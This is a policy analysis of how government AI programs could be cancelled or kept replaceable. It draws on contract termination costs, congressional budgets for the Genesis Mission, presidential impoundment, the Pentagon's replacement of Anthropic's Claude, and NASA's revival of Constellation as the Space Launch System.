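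A purchase commitment lets a private builder borrow against future sales. The commitment can be conditional, although lenders prefer it not to be. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, and it would have owed nothing if regulators had not authorized the vaccine. An AI program could similarly promise to buy access to a model only if the model passed its safety tests.

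### What the government owes when it stops

Nearly every federal procurement contract allows termination for convenience, which lets the government end the contract whenever that is in its interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor stops work, cancels its own orders and can then claim its costs so far, a reasonable profit on the finished work and the expense of closing down. Together these make up the government's termination liability, which excludes the profit the contractor hoped to make on the unfinished work.

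Termination liability can include rent. Under federal cost rules, a contractor can usually charge the government for an unexpired lease it needed for the contract, though it must try to end the lease or find another tenant. For an AI program that relied on leased data centers, rent could be the largest part of the liability.

Multiyear contracts add a cancellation ceiling, the most the government will pay if it drops the later years. The Congressional Research Service's *Multiyear Procurement (MYP) and Block Buy Contracting in Defense Acquisition* (2025) gives the example of a program to buy 20 aircraft over five years. The Pentagon can sign a contract for four aircraft each year, or a multiyear contract for all 20 at the start, with Congress still providing the money each year. The manufacturer may expand its factory because of the multiyear contract, and the cancellation payment compensates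 it for such investments if the later orders never come. If Congress withholds a year's money, the Pentagon must renegotiate, suspend or terminate the contract.

By law, the Pentagon can use these contracts only for products with a stable design and no excessive technical risk. A program to develop AGI could hardly qualify, since its product would change with every model. But Congress can make exceptions, as it did in 1997 when it let the Navy sign one contract for four Virginia-class submarines before work had begun on the first. No permanent law governs this looser arrangement, now called block buy contracting. Block buys can run for more than five years, though they are less likely to include cancellation penalties. The "broad multiyear contracting authority" that the U.S.-China Commission wants for AI would probably need a similar exception, and Congress would have to write its own limit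 on exit costs.

### A $60 billion program cancelled halfway

Suppose Congress starts a six-year AI program that costs $10 billion a year, then cancels it after three years. The remaining work would have cost $30 billion.

| Arrangement | Exit cost | Saved by stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly contracts, with a settlement of 10% of one year's work | $1 billion | $29 billion |
| A multiyear contract, with a ceiling of 20% of the remaining work | $6 billion | $24 billion |
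| Fixed leases for computing and power that account for half the remaining cost | $15 billion | $15 billion |

These figures assume that the contractor claims the whole ceiling and that nobody takes over the leases.

Exit costs can also change the decision. Suppose officials think the last three years of work are worth $20 billion. Finishing costs $29 billion more than stopping under yearly contracts and $24 billion more under the multiyear contract, so they stop in both cases. With the leases, finishing costs only $15 billion more, so they continue unless the expected harm from doing so exceeds $5 billion.

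If another company took over half the leases, the exit cost would fall to $7.5 billion. Finding such a company may be easy when computing is scarce. But if the government had closed the program because its models were dangerous, the new company might use the data centers to train similar models.

Someone also has to set aside the money to pay for cancellation. NASA and its contractors fought over who should do this in 2010, when the Constellation moon program faced cancellation. If nobody has reserved the $6 billion, an agency must take it from other work or ask Congress for more, which gives opponents of cancellation another chance to block it. A reserve would solve this but leave less money for the program itself.

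### The Genesis Mission's budget

The White House requested $1.2 billion for 2027 to fund a new Energy Department office of AI and quantum computing, which would oversee the Genesis Mission. Both chambers rejected the request, Wilkinson reported, but neither was trying to stop Genesis. The House Appropriations Committee refused to fund the office and instead increased support for AI and computing, including Genesis, within the Office of Science, according to its summary. The committee also asked for more detail on the mission's costs and infrastructure needs, according to the American Geophysical Union's newsletter (AGU, 2026).

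On November 12, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five draft funding bills. The energy bill would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three Energy Department offices, which is 39% of what the White House wanted for the new office.

It isn't clear where the $1.2 billion would have come from. The Congressional Research Service says it was unspent money from the infrastructure law. The House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* says the administration moved it from the Office of Science, whose request fell by $1.1 billion. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has accused the mission of imposing a "Genesis tax" on other research. According to AIP, a physics organization, Energy Secretary Chris Wright replied that the AI tools serve every scientific field. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes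 Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) says Gil, the mission's director, has also rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds. If Genesis does draw on general research accounts, denying it a separate budget line will not end it.

Neither chamber's bill has become law, and the current stopgap expires on December 11, 2026. According to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026), another stopgap is the most likely outcome. The White House has reportedly suggested an extension to March 31, while some Democrats prefer February. An extension to March 31 would keep Genesis on the previous year's budget for half the fiscal year. Stopgaps usually bar agencies from starting new activities, so they make a program hard to expand as well as hard to stop. If Congress misses the deadline, agencies will face their third funding lapse of 2026. But a lapse only suspends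 work, and laboratories with unspent no-year money can often continue for a while.

The Energy Department's budget is also only one source of money for Genesis. By July, federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to the program across 278 projects, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). The Senate's ceiling is less than a tenth of that, though the two figures may cover different periods. Several agencies get their money through other spending bills, so defunding Genesis completely would take several decisions or a government-wide ban like the one Congress imposed on Total Information Awareness.

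Companies have committed another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models, tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) and other help. Congress can't rescind a company's donation, but it could forbid agencies to accept donations after it cancels a program, or could count donations toward a spending ceiling. Without such a rule, agencies might keep running powerful models on donated computing after Congress had cut off funding.

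The Energy Department is still making commitments. In October it announced $159 million in Phase II awards and $96 million for early-career researchers (Graham, 2026, *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*). Once the department signs the agreements, recovering that money will be harder for Congress than cutting it from a budget request.

### Can a president stop a program that Congress has funded?

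Impoundment is a president's refusal to spend money that Congress has appropriated. Richard Nixon used it in the early 1970s to halt subsidized housing programs, among others, as the American Action Forum's *Can the President Impound Federal Spending?* recounts. Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which allows the president to withhold money in two ways:

- **Deferral** is a temporary delay. The president may defer spending only to provide for contingencies, to make savings from greater efficiency or changed requirements, or where another law specifically allows it.
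- **Rescission** is a permanent cancellation, which requires a new law. The president may propose one for any reason and withhold the money for 45 days while Congress is in session. If Congress hasn't agreed by then, the agency must release the money, and the president can't propose rescinding it again.

*What Is a Legal Deferral Under the Impoundment Control Act?*, from the left-leaning think tank CBPP, stresses that these are the only three grounds for a deferral. A policy disagreement isn't one of them. A dangerous finding might count as a contingency, but supporters of an AI program could dispute that in court. Congress could settle the matter by specifically authorizing a safety pause in the program's own law.

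Congress could also make a safety test a condition of releasing the money. A delay for necessary preparation isn't an impoundment. *Key ICA Concepts* (2025), from the government watchdog group CREW, gives the example of the housing department, which had to write regulations before it could launch a grant program.

Presidents have more freedom to stop a program when Congress funds a broad category such as "science". Unless the law says otherwise, officials can usually stop one project and spend the money on another in the same account. A president could therefore halt model training and fund safety research instead, without impounding any money. But the next president could move the money back just as easily.

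A rescission can be fairly quick. In May 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel $9.4 billion, and on July 24 he signed a law cancelling most of it. No president had succeeded with this procedure since 1992, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act* (2025). The Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority, rather than the 60 votes most bills need in practice. The law took back about $1.1 billion in advance appropriations for public broadcasting, which Congress had funded two years ahead to shield it from political pressure.

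Other actions that year were faster and legally more doubtful. On January 20, 2025, Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid, and within days officials were telling contractors to stop work. By March 10 the administration had cancelled 83% of the programs at the US Agency for International Development, which closed that July. A judge ordered the government to pay for finished work, and the Supreme Court declined to block the order. PolicyRisk notes that courts also blocked a much broader freeze on federal grants and contracts.

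In late August 2025, Trump proposed rescinding another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The fiscal year would end before Congress's 45 days to consider the proposal were up, so the money could expire without a vote. GAO considers this tactic, known as a pocket rescission, illegal. But on September 26 the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion while a lawsuit continued, and the money was due to expire four days later. The tactic works only on money that expires, so it would not affect most of the Office of Science's budget.

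A president can stop a large program in weeks, even though courts might later rule the move illegal. The comptroller general, who heads GAO, can sue to make an agency release money, but the post still had no permanent holder in October 2026, according to fedbudgetguy's news roundup, *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*.

That speed would be valuable if an AI program became dangerous. But a president determined to win an AI race could use the same power to withhold the safety testers' money while training continued. Congress could allow the president to pause training after a specified finding but forbid any delay in funding for testing and security. The pause would leave the program's legal authority and money in place, so keeping it stopped would still require an act of Congress.

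### What an easy exit costs

Contractors charge more when their customer can leave. The Congressional Research Service reports that estimates of the savings from multiyear defense contracts range from under 5% to over 15%, with many between 5% and 10%. The Pentagon's cost office estimated savings of 2% to 8% for four aircraft programs. Part of the savings comes from buying components in bulk, and part from contractors being more willing to train workers and modernize factories. The estimates are hard to check because nobody knows what the same aircraft would have cost under yearly contracts. GAO found in 2008 that the Pentagon made little effort to check whether the savings had materialized.

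In the $60 billion example, a 5% saving is worth $3 billion if the program finishes. If Congress cancels it halfway, the government has saved $1.5 billion but pays $5 billion more to cancel than it would under yearly contracts, a net loss of $3.5 billion. The multiyear contract is therefore cheaper on average if the chance of cancellation is below about 46%. With a saving of only 2%, that limit falls to about 21%.

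Fixed leases are a worse deal than yearly contracts because leaving them costs $14 billion more. Even if they save 5%, they are cheaper only when the chance of cancellation is below about 19%.

On price alone, then, a multiyear contract could be a good deal even for a program with a substantial chance of cancellation. But this leaves out the harm that would result if officials ignored a danger to avoid the exit cost. The savings on aircraft also may not carry over to AI. Computing usually gets cheaper, so a government that fixed its price for six years might pay more than if it bought each year.

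Yearly funding makes planning harder and discourages private investment, even if nobody cancels the program. Long contracts give a program stability, but they shift the risk of budget cuts to programs without them. The Congressional Research Service warns that when Congress cuts defense purchases, the cuts may fall more heavily on programs without multiyear contracts. If an AI program had long contracts for training and yearly funding for safety testing, a budget cut would probably fall on the testing.

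Congress could limit that damage by making long commitments only for things with other uses, such as buildings, power and general-purpose computing, and by giving agencies the right to transfer them. It would fund each large training run separately, after a review, and contract for safety testing for at least as long as for computing. Builders would still have a paying customer. In the example, if other agencies had a real use for two-thirds of the leased capacity, the exit cost would fall from $15 billion to $5 billion.

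## Do limits on contractor concentration make a program easier to end?

The cost of leaving a contract also depends on who else could do the work. Contractor concentration is the degree to which a program depends on one or a few companies. Reducing it makes any single company easier to drop but can make the whole program harder to end, because when work is spread over more companies and places, more people have a reason to defend the program.

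### Bargaining power and votes

A company with no ready substitute has bargaining power. Suppose replacing it would cost the government $3 billion in delays, retraining and new equipment. The company could then raise its price by almost that much, or refuse an expensive safety condition, and the government would still be better off staying. If a second supplier's model already runs on the same systems, switching might cost only $500 million. If keeping that supplier ready cost $400 million a year, it would be worth the money when the chance of having to switch was above 16% a year, even if the competition did not lower prices.

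Ending the whole program depends more on votes in Congress. If each of the 435 House members had a 45% chance of supporting an AI program, it would get about 196 votes on average, 22 short of a majority.

| Where the money goes | Extra support in each of those districts | Expected votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere in particular | None | 196 |
| 50 districts | 35 percentage points | 213 |
| 300 districts | 10 percentage points | 226 |

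The program survives only if it spreads its money across many districts. This assumes that the first few jobs in a district do more to change a legislator's mind than later ones, which seems likely but is hard to measure.

The record is mixed. Congress let hundreds of military bases close partly because most members had none at risk in their districts. But it kept funding an over-budget plutonium plant in South Carolina even though the construction jobs were concentrated there. One company with billions at stake may also lobby harder than 300 grant recipients who would each lose a little. Limits on concentration make individual contracts easier to end, but by spreading the benefits they probably make the whole program harder to end.

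### The Pentagon's cloud contract

In July 2018 the Pentagon invited bids for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a contract worth up to $10 billion for cloud computing across the department. It wanted a single supplier, partly so that all its systems would work together, and in October 2019 it chose Microsoft. Amazon challenged the award, alleging that President Trump's dislike of its founder, Jeff Bezos, had influenced it. Oracle brought a separate case. In April 2021 a court allowed Amazon's claim of political influence to proceed, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI that July, as CSIS's *The Pentagon Issues Order 66 to Terminate JEDI* recounts.

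The official reason for the cancellation was that the military's needs had changed. But the Department of Defense's *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract* also says that the military still lacked the cloud services it needed, and it announces a successor contract with several suppliers. At the time, the department thought only Microsoft and Amazon could do the work. By the end of 2022, Google and Oracle had qualified too, and the four companies received contracts worth up to $9 billion combined.

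HSToday reported that the Pentagon committed no money when it awarded the new contracts and pays only for individual orders. It can stop ordering from one company and give the next job to another, with few outstanding claims to settle.

Lawsuits kept Microsoft from becoming an established contractor under JEDI, so the case doesn't show how hard it is to remove one. Choosing a single winner made the contract easier to attack, because every losing bidder had a reason to sue. Amazon and Oracle now each have a share of the successor contract, which gives them an interest in keeping it.

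### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon hired Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, according to *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025). But Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reported in March 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had been the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

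By then Anthropic and the Pentagon had fallen out. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes". On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and set a six-month period for moving its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, and the company pointed out this contradiction in court, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

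OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of Anthropic's formal blacklisting. A source close to Palantir, the software company that hosted Claude on those networks, told Scientific American that changing the model was simple. The rest of the switch was slower because a replacement needed security approval and staff had built their working habits around Claude. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there takes months.

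In mid-March the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic tools then in use in military operations in Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By September 10 about 90% of the work had moved, Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The Pentagon finished more than a month after Hegseth's deadline, according to Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), so the change took over seven months.

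Palantir's chief technology officer said the replacement had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir sells the system the models run in, so he was unlikely to report problems. Michael also praised the new models, but he called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whichever company made it. The Pentagon had contracts with four companies, but no second supplier it could use immediately.

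The Pentagon's use of AI grew in the meantime. In August, it added ChatGPT and Grok to its department-wide AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Generals and investors had started contacting small defense AI companies (Stone 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*).

### The court cases

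Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors do no business with the company.

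On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by a vote of two to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree because it has reversed three major rulings that favored the government since 2018. As of early December 2026, the court had not announced a decision, and that designation remained in force.

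Lawsuits delayed JEDI for well over a year, but they didn't stop the removal of Claude. In April the appeals court had refused to suspend the designation, partly because it did not want judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. A government that drops a supplier on security grounds can probably do so before any legal challenge is resolved.

The Pentagon dropped Anthropic because it objected to the company's limits on how it could use Claude, not because the model was too dangerous. A contractor that refuses risky work can slow a program only while it is hard to replace, so a second supplier weakens this check as well as the contractor's power over prices. The check can partly survive, as when OpenAI, after a public and internal backlash, added surveillance limits like those Anthropic had wanted. But the law shouldn't rely on companies to refuse risky work, because the next supplier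 may accept it.

### Tools for keeping suppliers replaceable

Legislators and contract managers have several ways to reduce dependence on one company, and most of them have a cost for cancellability.

| Tool | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Share cap | No company may receive more than a set share of yearly spending | Fails if too few companies qualify |
| Second supplier | Another company does part of the same work and keeps its security approvals current | Two companies now build powerful models |
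| Government-owned computing and data rights | The government owns the data centers and can give the code, data and model weights to a new contractor | A revived program could use them too |
| Common interface | Software sends every request in one standard format, which any supplier's model can handle | Models still behave differently |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | A company that helps write the requirements can't bid for the work, and officials can't own its shares | Experts are scarce, so agencies will want exceptions |
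| Separate evaluator | An organization that builds nothing for the program tests its models | Its income may end with the program |

A second supplier has to do real work for the program to be a usable backup. An agency could, for example, give it 20% of the tasks and move the other 80% to it for one week a year. This would show in advance how long a full switch takes. But if both suppliers train frontier models, there are two sets of model weights to guard, and competition gives each company a reason to hurry.

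Common interfaces let the government change suppliers without rewriting its software. CSIS describes Air Force software projects that follow a "build once, deploy anywhere" approach, and notes that moving from one company's cloud to another's works only if developers have planned for both. Common interfaces don't help staff who have learned one model's habits. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's typical errors while its replacement makes different ones. Switching models in an emergency could therefore be dangerous, so the yearly drill should train people as well as test software.

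If the government owns the computing equipment, a contractor cannot withhold it, and officials can cut the electricity themselves. But the government then bears the full cost of an idle data center, which gives officials a reason to find new uses for it.

Data rights pose a similar problem because the files a new contractor needs to continue the work are also the ones needed to restart a cancelled program. A contract could let the government transfer the files while the program is authorized and require the company to seal or delete them once Congress ends it.

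Conflict-of-interest rules matter most when officials decide what to buy. A company that helps write a requirement can tailor it to its own product, and a narrow requirement makes it easier to certify an over-budget program for continuation under the Nunn-McCurdy Act. Oracle accused Amazon of improperly influencing the requirements for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract, but lost its lawsuit.

Evaluators also need protection from their own financial interests. An evaluator that hopes to win a later contract to build models has a reason to please the program's managers, and if its funding ends with the program, its staff will lose their jobs when its findings lead to closure. Congress could bar evaluators from bidding on development work for several years and fund them for a year or two after any closure.

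### Too few companies for a strict cap

Few companies can train the strongest models, because the work needs enormous data centers and scarce specialists. The small companies that gained from Anthropic's removal can sell the Pentagon useful tools, but most of them couldn't take over a leading developer's work.

The number of suppliers limits how low a program can cap each company's share of its money. A 25% cap requires at least four suppliers. The Pentagon had four in July 2025 and three after it dropped Anthropic. With three, at least one must receive a third or more of the money, so a 25% cap would be impossible to meet as soon as officials dropped any company. A 40% cap could still be met after the loss of one company, but not of two.

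A cap in dollars would work differently. If each company may receive at most $4 billion a year, a program with three suppliers can spend up to $12 billion a year. If officials drop one for failing a safety test, the limit falls to $8 billion, because the other two can't take over its share. The program would therefore shrink as problems accumulated. Supporters of an AI race would dislike the cap for that reason, and Congress could raise it.

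Caps on model developers also don't limit other kinds of dependence. When the Pentagon replaced Claude, it kept Palantir, whose Maven system now runs other companies' models. Replacing Palantir might be harder than replacing any one model. Google supplies both models and cloud computing to the Pentagon, and competing AI companies often buy the same chips. A useful rule would count a company's share of models, software platforms, cloud computing and chips separately.

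### The Genesis Mission's many partners

The Genesis Mission has the opposite problem to contractor concentration, since its work is spread across many institutions. In July 2026 the Department of Energy selected 278 projects with 342 participating institutions, according to its announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026).

| Type of institution | Participants | Projects led |
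|---|---|---|
| Companies | 157 | 19 |
| Universities | 142 | 168 |
| National laboratories | 16 | 87 |
| Nonprofits | 13 | 4 |
| Other | 14 | 0 |

The October awards brought the first-year total to 297 projects. The department described the selection as "spanning all 50 states", though that phrase may refer to the applications rather than the winners. Wilkinson reported that the mission's consortium of outside partners grew from about 40 organizations in July to around 70 in November.

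The department could have good scientific reasons for this spread, since the best teams in fusion, chip design and enzyme research don't all work in one place. The spread also means that many members of Congress now have a university or company in their state that would lose money if Genesis closed. Congressional support for the mission still has limits, since both chambers refused to fund its new office.

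The department can still cancel a selected project easily, but only until it signs that project's award agreement. Its July announcement warns that selection isn't a promise of money and that officials may withdraw a selection for any reason during negotiations.

Most of these teams want to use AI for science and don't particularly need the government to train a more powerful model. But they will share a platform that gives them models, software and time on supercomputers. If Congress shut down the platform because of one dangerous model, all of them would have a reason to object.

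Congress could reduce that conflict by putting research grants and frontier model training into separate laws with separate budgets. It could also promise researchers continued access to older models that had passed their safety tests. A university in Illinois would then lose little if the government stopped training new models. Managers would probably resist, because the scientists are their best advocates, and some researchers would still want the stronger models.

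### What the limits can do

Limits on contractor concentration mainly help a government carry out a decision to stop. If every company can be replaced, none can threaten to cut off software that hospitals or soldiers use if its contract ends, and officials can close a dangerous project at one company without waiting seven months for another to replace it. The limits do little to make a government decide to end the whole program, because replaceable suppliers make the program easier to continue.

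Limits on contractor concentration may make it harder for a cancelled program to stay cancelled, because they spread the work across more developers. Each additional developer has trained staff, code and perhaps weights that a new sponsor could use. The contractor that built the Total Information Awareness prototype needed only one new sponsor to continue the work, and NASA carried contractors over from its cancelled Constellation program to the next one. A ban on the dangerous activity would have to cover every company that had worked on the program, including those that officials had already dropped.

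## Why did NASA's cancelled moon program return as the Space Launch System?

Unlike Total Information Awareness, which survived in a secret budget, NASA's Constellation moon program came back in public, through a law that President Obama signed eight months after he proposed ending the program. Congress replaced Constellation's rockets with a new one, the Space Launch System (SLS), and told NASA to build it with the same companies and workers where possible.

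### An underfunded plan

President George W. Bush announced a return to the Moon in January 2004, less than a year after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. He wanted astronauts on the Moon by 2020 and eventually on Mars. NASA would retire the shuttle and build four vehicles under the Constellation program:

- Ares I, a rocket to launch astronauts into Earth orbit;
- Orion, the capsule they would ride in;
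- Ares V, a much larger rocket for sending people and equipment to the Moon; and
- Altair, a lunar lander.

Congress endorsed the goal of returning to the Moon in 2005 and 2008 but never fully funded it. NASA estimated the cost of reaching the Moon at $64 billion in 2004 and $104 billion a year later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Future of NASA*. In 2007 GAO put the cost of Bush's whole plan at $230 billion over two decades.

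In 2009 the Obama administration asked a committee under Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, to review the program. The committee thought Ares I would first carry a crew in 2017, not 2015. By then the rocket would have been too late for its first destination, the International Space Station, which NASA planned to stop using at the end of 2015. On the existing budget, astronauts would reach the Moon "well into the 2030s, if ever". An extra $3 billion a year could get them there by the mid-2020s.

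The committee listed five options and recommended none. Obama could cite its report as proof that Constellation was unaffordable, while the program's supporters could use it to argue that Congress should spend more.

### The ban on ending Constellation

In December 2009, before Obama had decided what to do about Constellation, Congress barred NASA from using exploration money for "the termination or elimination of any program, project, or activity" of Constellation, as quoted in GAO's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (2010). It also barred NASA from starting a replacement, and both bans would last until a later appropriations act lifted them. House lawmakers explained that the administration had not yet made a "bona fide proposal", according to Space.com's *Final NASA Spending Bill Includes Protections for Moon Program*. They were reserving the decision for Congress but not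 necessarily promising to keep the program.

In February 2010, Obama proposed cancelling Constellation, dropping the Moon as NASA's main goal, paying private companies to fly astronauts to the space station and developing new technology for later missions. Most members of Congress disliked the plan because they worried about aerospace jobs, the lack of a destination and the risk that private companies would fail. In April Obama restored a reduced version of Orion as an escape capsule for the station and promised to choose a design for a heavy rocket by 2015.

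NASA now had to keep running a program that it expected to close. NASA and its contractors then disagreed over termination liability, the cost of closing the program, which NASA estimated at $994 million, more than a quarter of its $3.7 billion exploration budget for the year. NASA told the contractors to set aside money for these costs from funds it had already given them. The contractors replied that NASA normally reimbursed such costs, Spaceflight Now reported.

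SpaceNews reported that three of the five main contractors told GAO they were cutting or reassigning staff, and that one blamed the changes on NASA's new practice on termination liability. Members of Congress from Utah and Alabama accused the administration of using spending rules to get around the ban. GAO (2010) disagreed, finding that NASA was still funding the main contracts and was spending its exploration money faster than in the previous two years.

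A ban on termination can therefore preserve a program legally while its workforce shrinks, and it is also expensive. On October 11, 2010, Obama signed the law replacing Constellation, but a stopgap budget kept the old ban in force. NASA's inspector general estimated that if the ban lasted all year, the agency would spend $575 million on work it no longer wanted. Congress lifted the ban in April 2011.

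### How Congress wrote the successor

The law was the *National Aeronautics and Space Administration Authorization Act of 2010*. Three of its sections brought much of Constellation back.

Section 302 ordered NASA to start developing the SLS as soon as practicable. The rocket would lift 70 to 100 tons into low orbit at first and at least 130 tons with an added upper stage. Congress set a goal of having the main part of the rocket working by the end of 2016. It also told NASA to "extend or modify existing vehicle development and associated contracts" where practicable, partly to "limit NASA's termination liability costs", meaning the expense of ending the old contracts.

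Section 303 required NASA to continue developing a crew vehicle based on Orion's designs. Section 304 required it to use "existing contracts, investments, workforce, industrial base, and capabilities" from the shuttle, Orion and Ares I where practicable. It also required NASA to finish a test stand in Mississippi that the agency had begun building for an Ares rocket engine. NASA completed the stand in 2014 for $349 million and then mothballed it.

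The act authorized $10.8 billion over three years for the SLS and the crew vehicle, and $1.3 billion for private crew flights. Congress matched Obama's total request for NASA but moved money from his new technology programs to the rocket and capsule.

| Part of the old program | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Orion capsule (Lockheed Martin) | Continued, and kept its name |
| Ares I solid rocket booster (ATK, now part of Northrop Grumman) | Two similar boosters launch the SLS |
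| Ares I upper stage contract (Boeing) | NASA changed it to cover the SLS core stage |
| Space shuttle main engines | Four of them power the core stage |
| Ares I | Ended; private companies now fly astronauts to the space station |
| Ares V | Ended as a design; the SLS took over its purpose |
| Altair lander | Ended; NASA later hired SpaceX and Blue Origin to build landers |
| Moon landing by 2020 | Ended; President Trump made the Moon the goal again in his first term |

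### What the successor cost

The SLS first flew in November 2022, without a crew and almost six years after the date in the act. NASA also missed a later commitment, tracked by GAO, to launch by November 2018. The inspector general estimated in 2021 that each of the first four missions would cost $4.1 billion for the rocket, capsule and ground systems, excluding development costs.

Using old hardware didn't bring the savings Congress might have expected. In 2023 the inspector general found that the booster and engine contracts were about $6 billion over NASA's original projections and more than six years late. That same year, senior NASA officials told GAO that the rocket was unaffordable at its current cost.

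Defenders of the SLS can point out that it works. Its first flight sent an uncrewed Orion capsule around the Moon and back, and in 2026 the Artemis II mission carried four astronauts around the Moon, the first people to go there since 1972. No private company had a rocket of this class in 2010, and SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, which is smaller, didn't fly until 2018. The lunar lander SpaceX is building for NASA is also well behind schedule. Congress wanted a program that would outlast a president, and the SLS has continued through three changes of administration.

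### The Artemis cancellations of 2026

In 2025 the White House proposed retiring the SLS and Orion after their third flight, but Congress again refused. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas added $4.1 billion to that summer's budget law to fund the rockets for the fourth and fifth flights, according to SpacePolicyOnline.com's *NASA Makes a “Course Correction” for the Artemis Program* (2026).

On February 27, 2026, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, announced that NASA would keep the SLS but stop upgrading it, and would try to launch one every ten months instead of about every three years. NASA later gave up Gateway, a planned space station in lunar orbit, in favor of a base on the Moon. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026) describes the stop-work orders NASA issued for four systems.

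| System | Contractor | Early contract value | Value when work stopped | Stop-work order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration Upper Stage, a more powerful top section for the SLS | Boeing | $962 million | Almost $2 billion | March 2026 |
| Universal Stage Adapter, which would connect that stage to Orion | Dynetics | $131 million | Almost $353 million | February 2026 |
| Mobile Launcher 2, a launch tower for the larger rocket | Bechtel | $383 million | Almost $1.6 billion | February 2026 |
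| HALO, a living module for Gateway | Northrop Grumman | $1.3 billion | $1.9 billion | April 2026 |

Together, the contracts had grown in value from nearly $2.8 billion to $5.9 billion, though NASA hadn't necessarily spent all of that money. Some of the hardware may still be useful. NASA is considering using HALO on the Moon's surface and has begun taking parts from the new launch tower as spares for the old one, according to RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2026).

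The inspector general projected that the first three systems would have cost about $6.2 billion to complete, roughly $2.2 billion more than their contract values when work stopped. NASA agreed that all four had serious problems but objected that the projections were based on an outdated plan.

Poor performance had not stopped these contracts earlier. NASA signed HALO's fixed-price contract when its own analyses showed less than a 1% chance of meeting the launch date. About two years later, independent reviewers put the chance of meeting a revised date at zero. Work continued until NASA no longer wanted Gateway.

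Isaacman could cancel the hardware because he offered its supporters something else. Boeing lost the upper stage but could expect to build core stages more often. Lockheed Martin supported the plan, as did United Launch Alliance, which already made a possible replacement for the upper stage. Senator Katie Britt called the plan "great news for Alabama", where NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center manages the SLS. Aerospace America's *Inside NASA Marshall’s progress on Artemis III hardware* (2026) reported that by August Marshall had plans for a new upper stage.

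The 2010 act had required NASA to build the 130-ton version that Isaacman abandoned. Brian Babin, the chair of the House science committee, asked how NASA would comply with other long-standing requirements but supported the faster launch schedule. Few members of Congress had a reason to enforce the 130-ton requirement once the contractors were content.

Isaacman has since promised an end to "programs too big to fail" and said NASA will not accommodate "the lobby of suppliers" (Cowing, 2026, *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026*). But SLS, the largest program that fits his description, is still running. As of December 2026, NASA plans to launch the next SLS in mid-2027, test Orion with the private landers in Earth orbit, and attempt a Moon landing in 2028.

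### Why did Congress bring it back?

The most common explanation is that Congress wanted to protect jobs, and the 2010 act supports this with provisions on workers and existing contracts. Two Alabama representatives were also among the 15 House members who asked GAO to investigate NASA. The parts of the program that survived were the ones with large workforces. Altair, the lander NASA would need to put people on the Moon, had barely been started and was dropped with little resistance.

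But the House passed the act by 304 votes to 118, and many who voted for it had little NASA work in their districts. Members with thousands of local jobs at stake cared a great deal, and most of the others had no strong reason to oppose them.

Obama also offered Congress too little to replace the program he wanted to cancel. The shuttle was about to retire, private crew capsules didn't exist yet, and he had put off the decision on a heavy rocket until 2015. When he did offer a replacement, Congress largely accepted it. Private companies took over the job of Ares I, which was never revived. Isaacman's 2026 plan succeeded partly because it also offered replacements.

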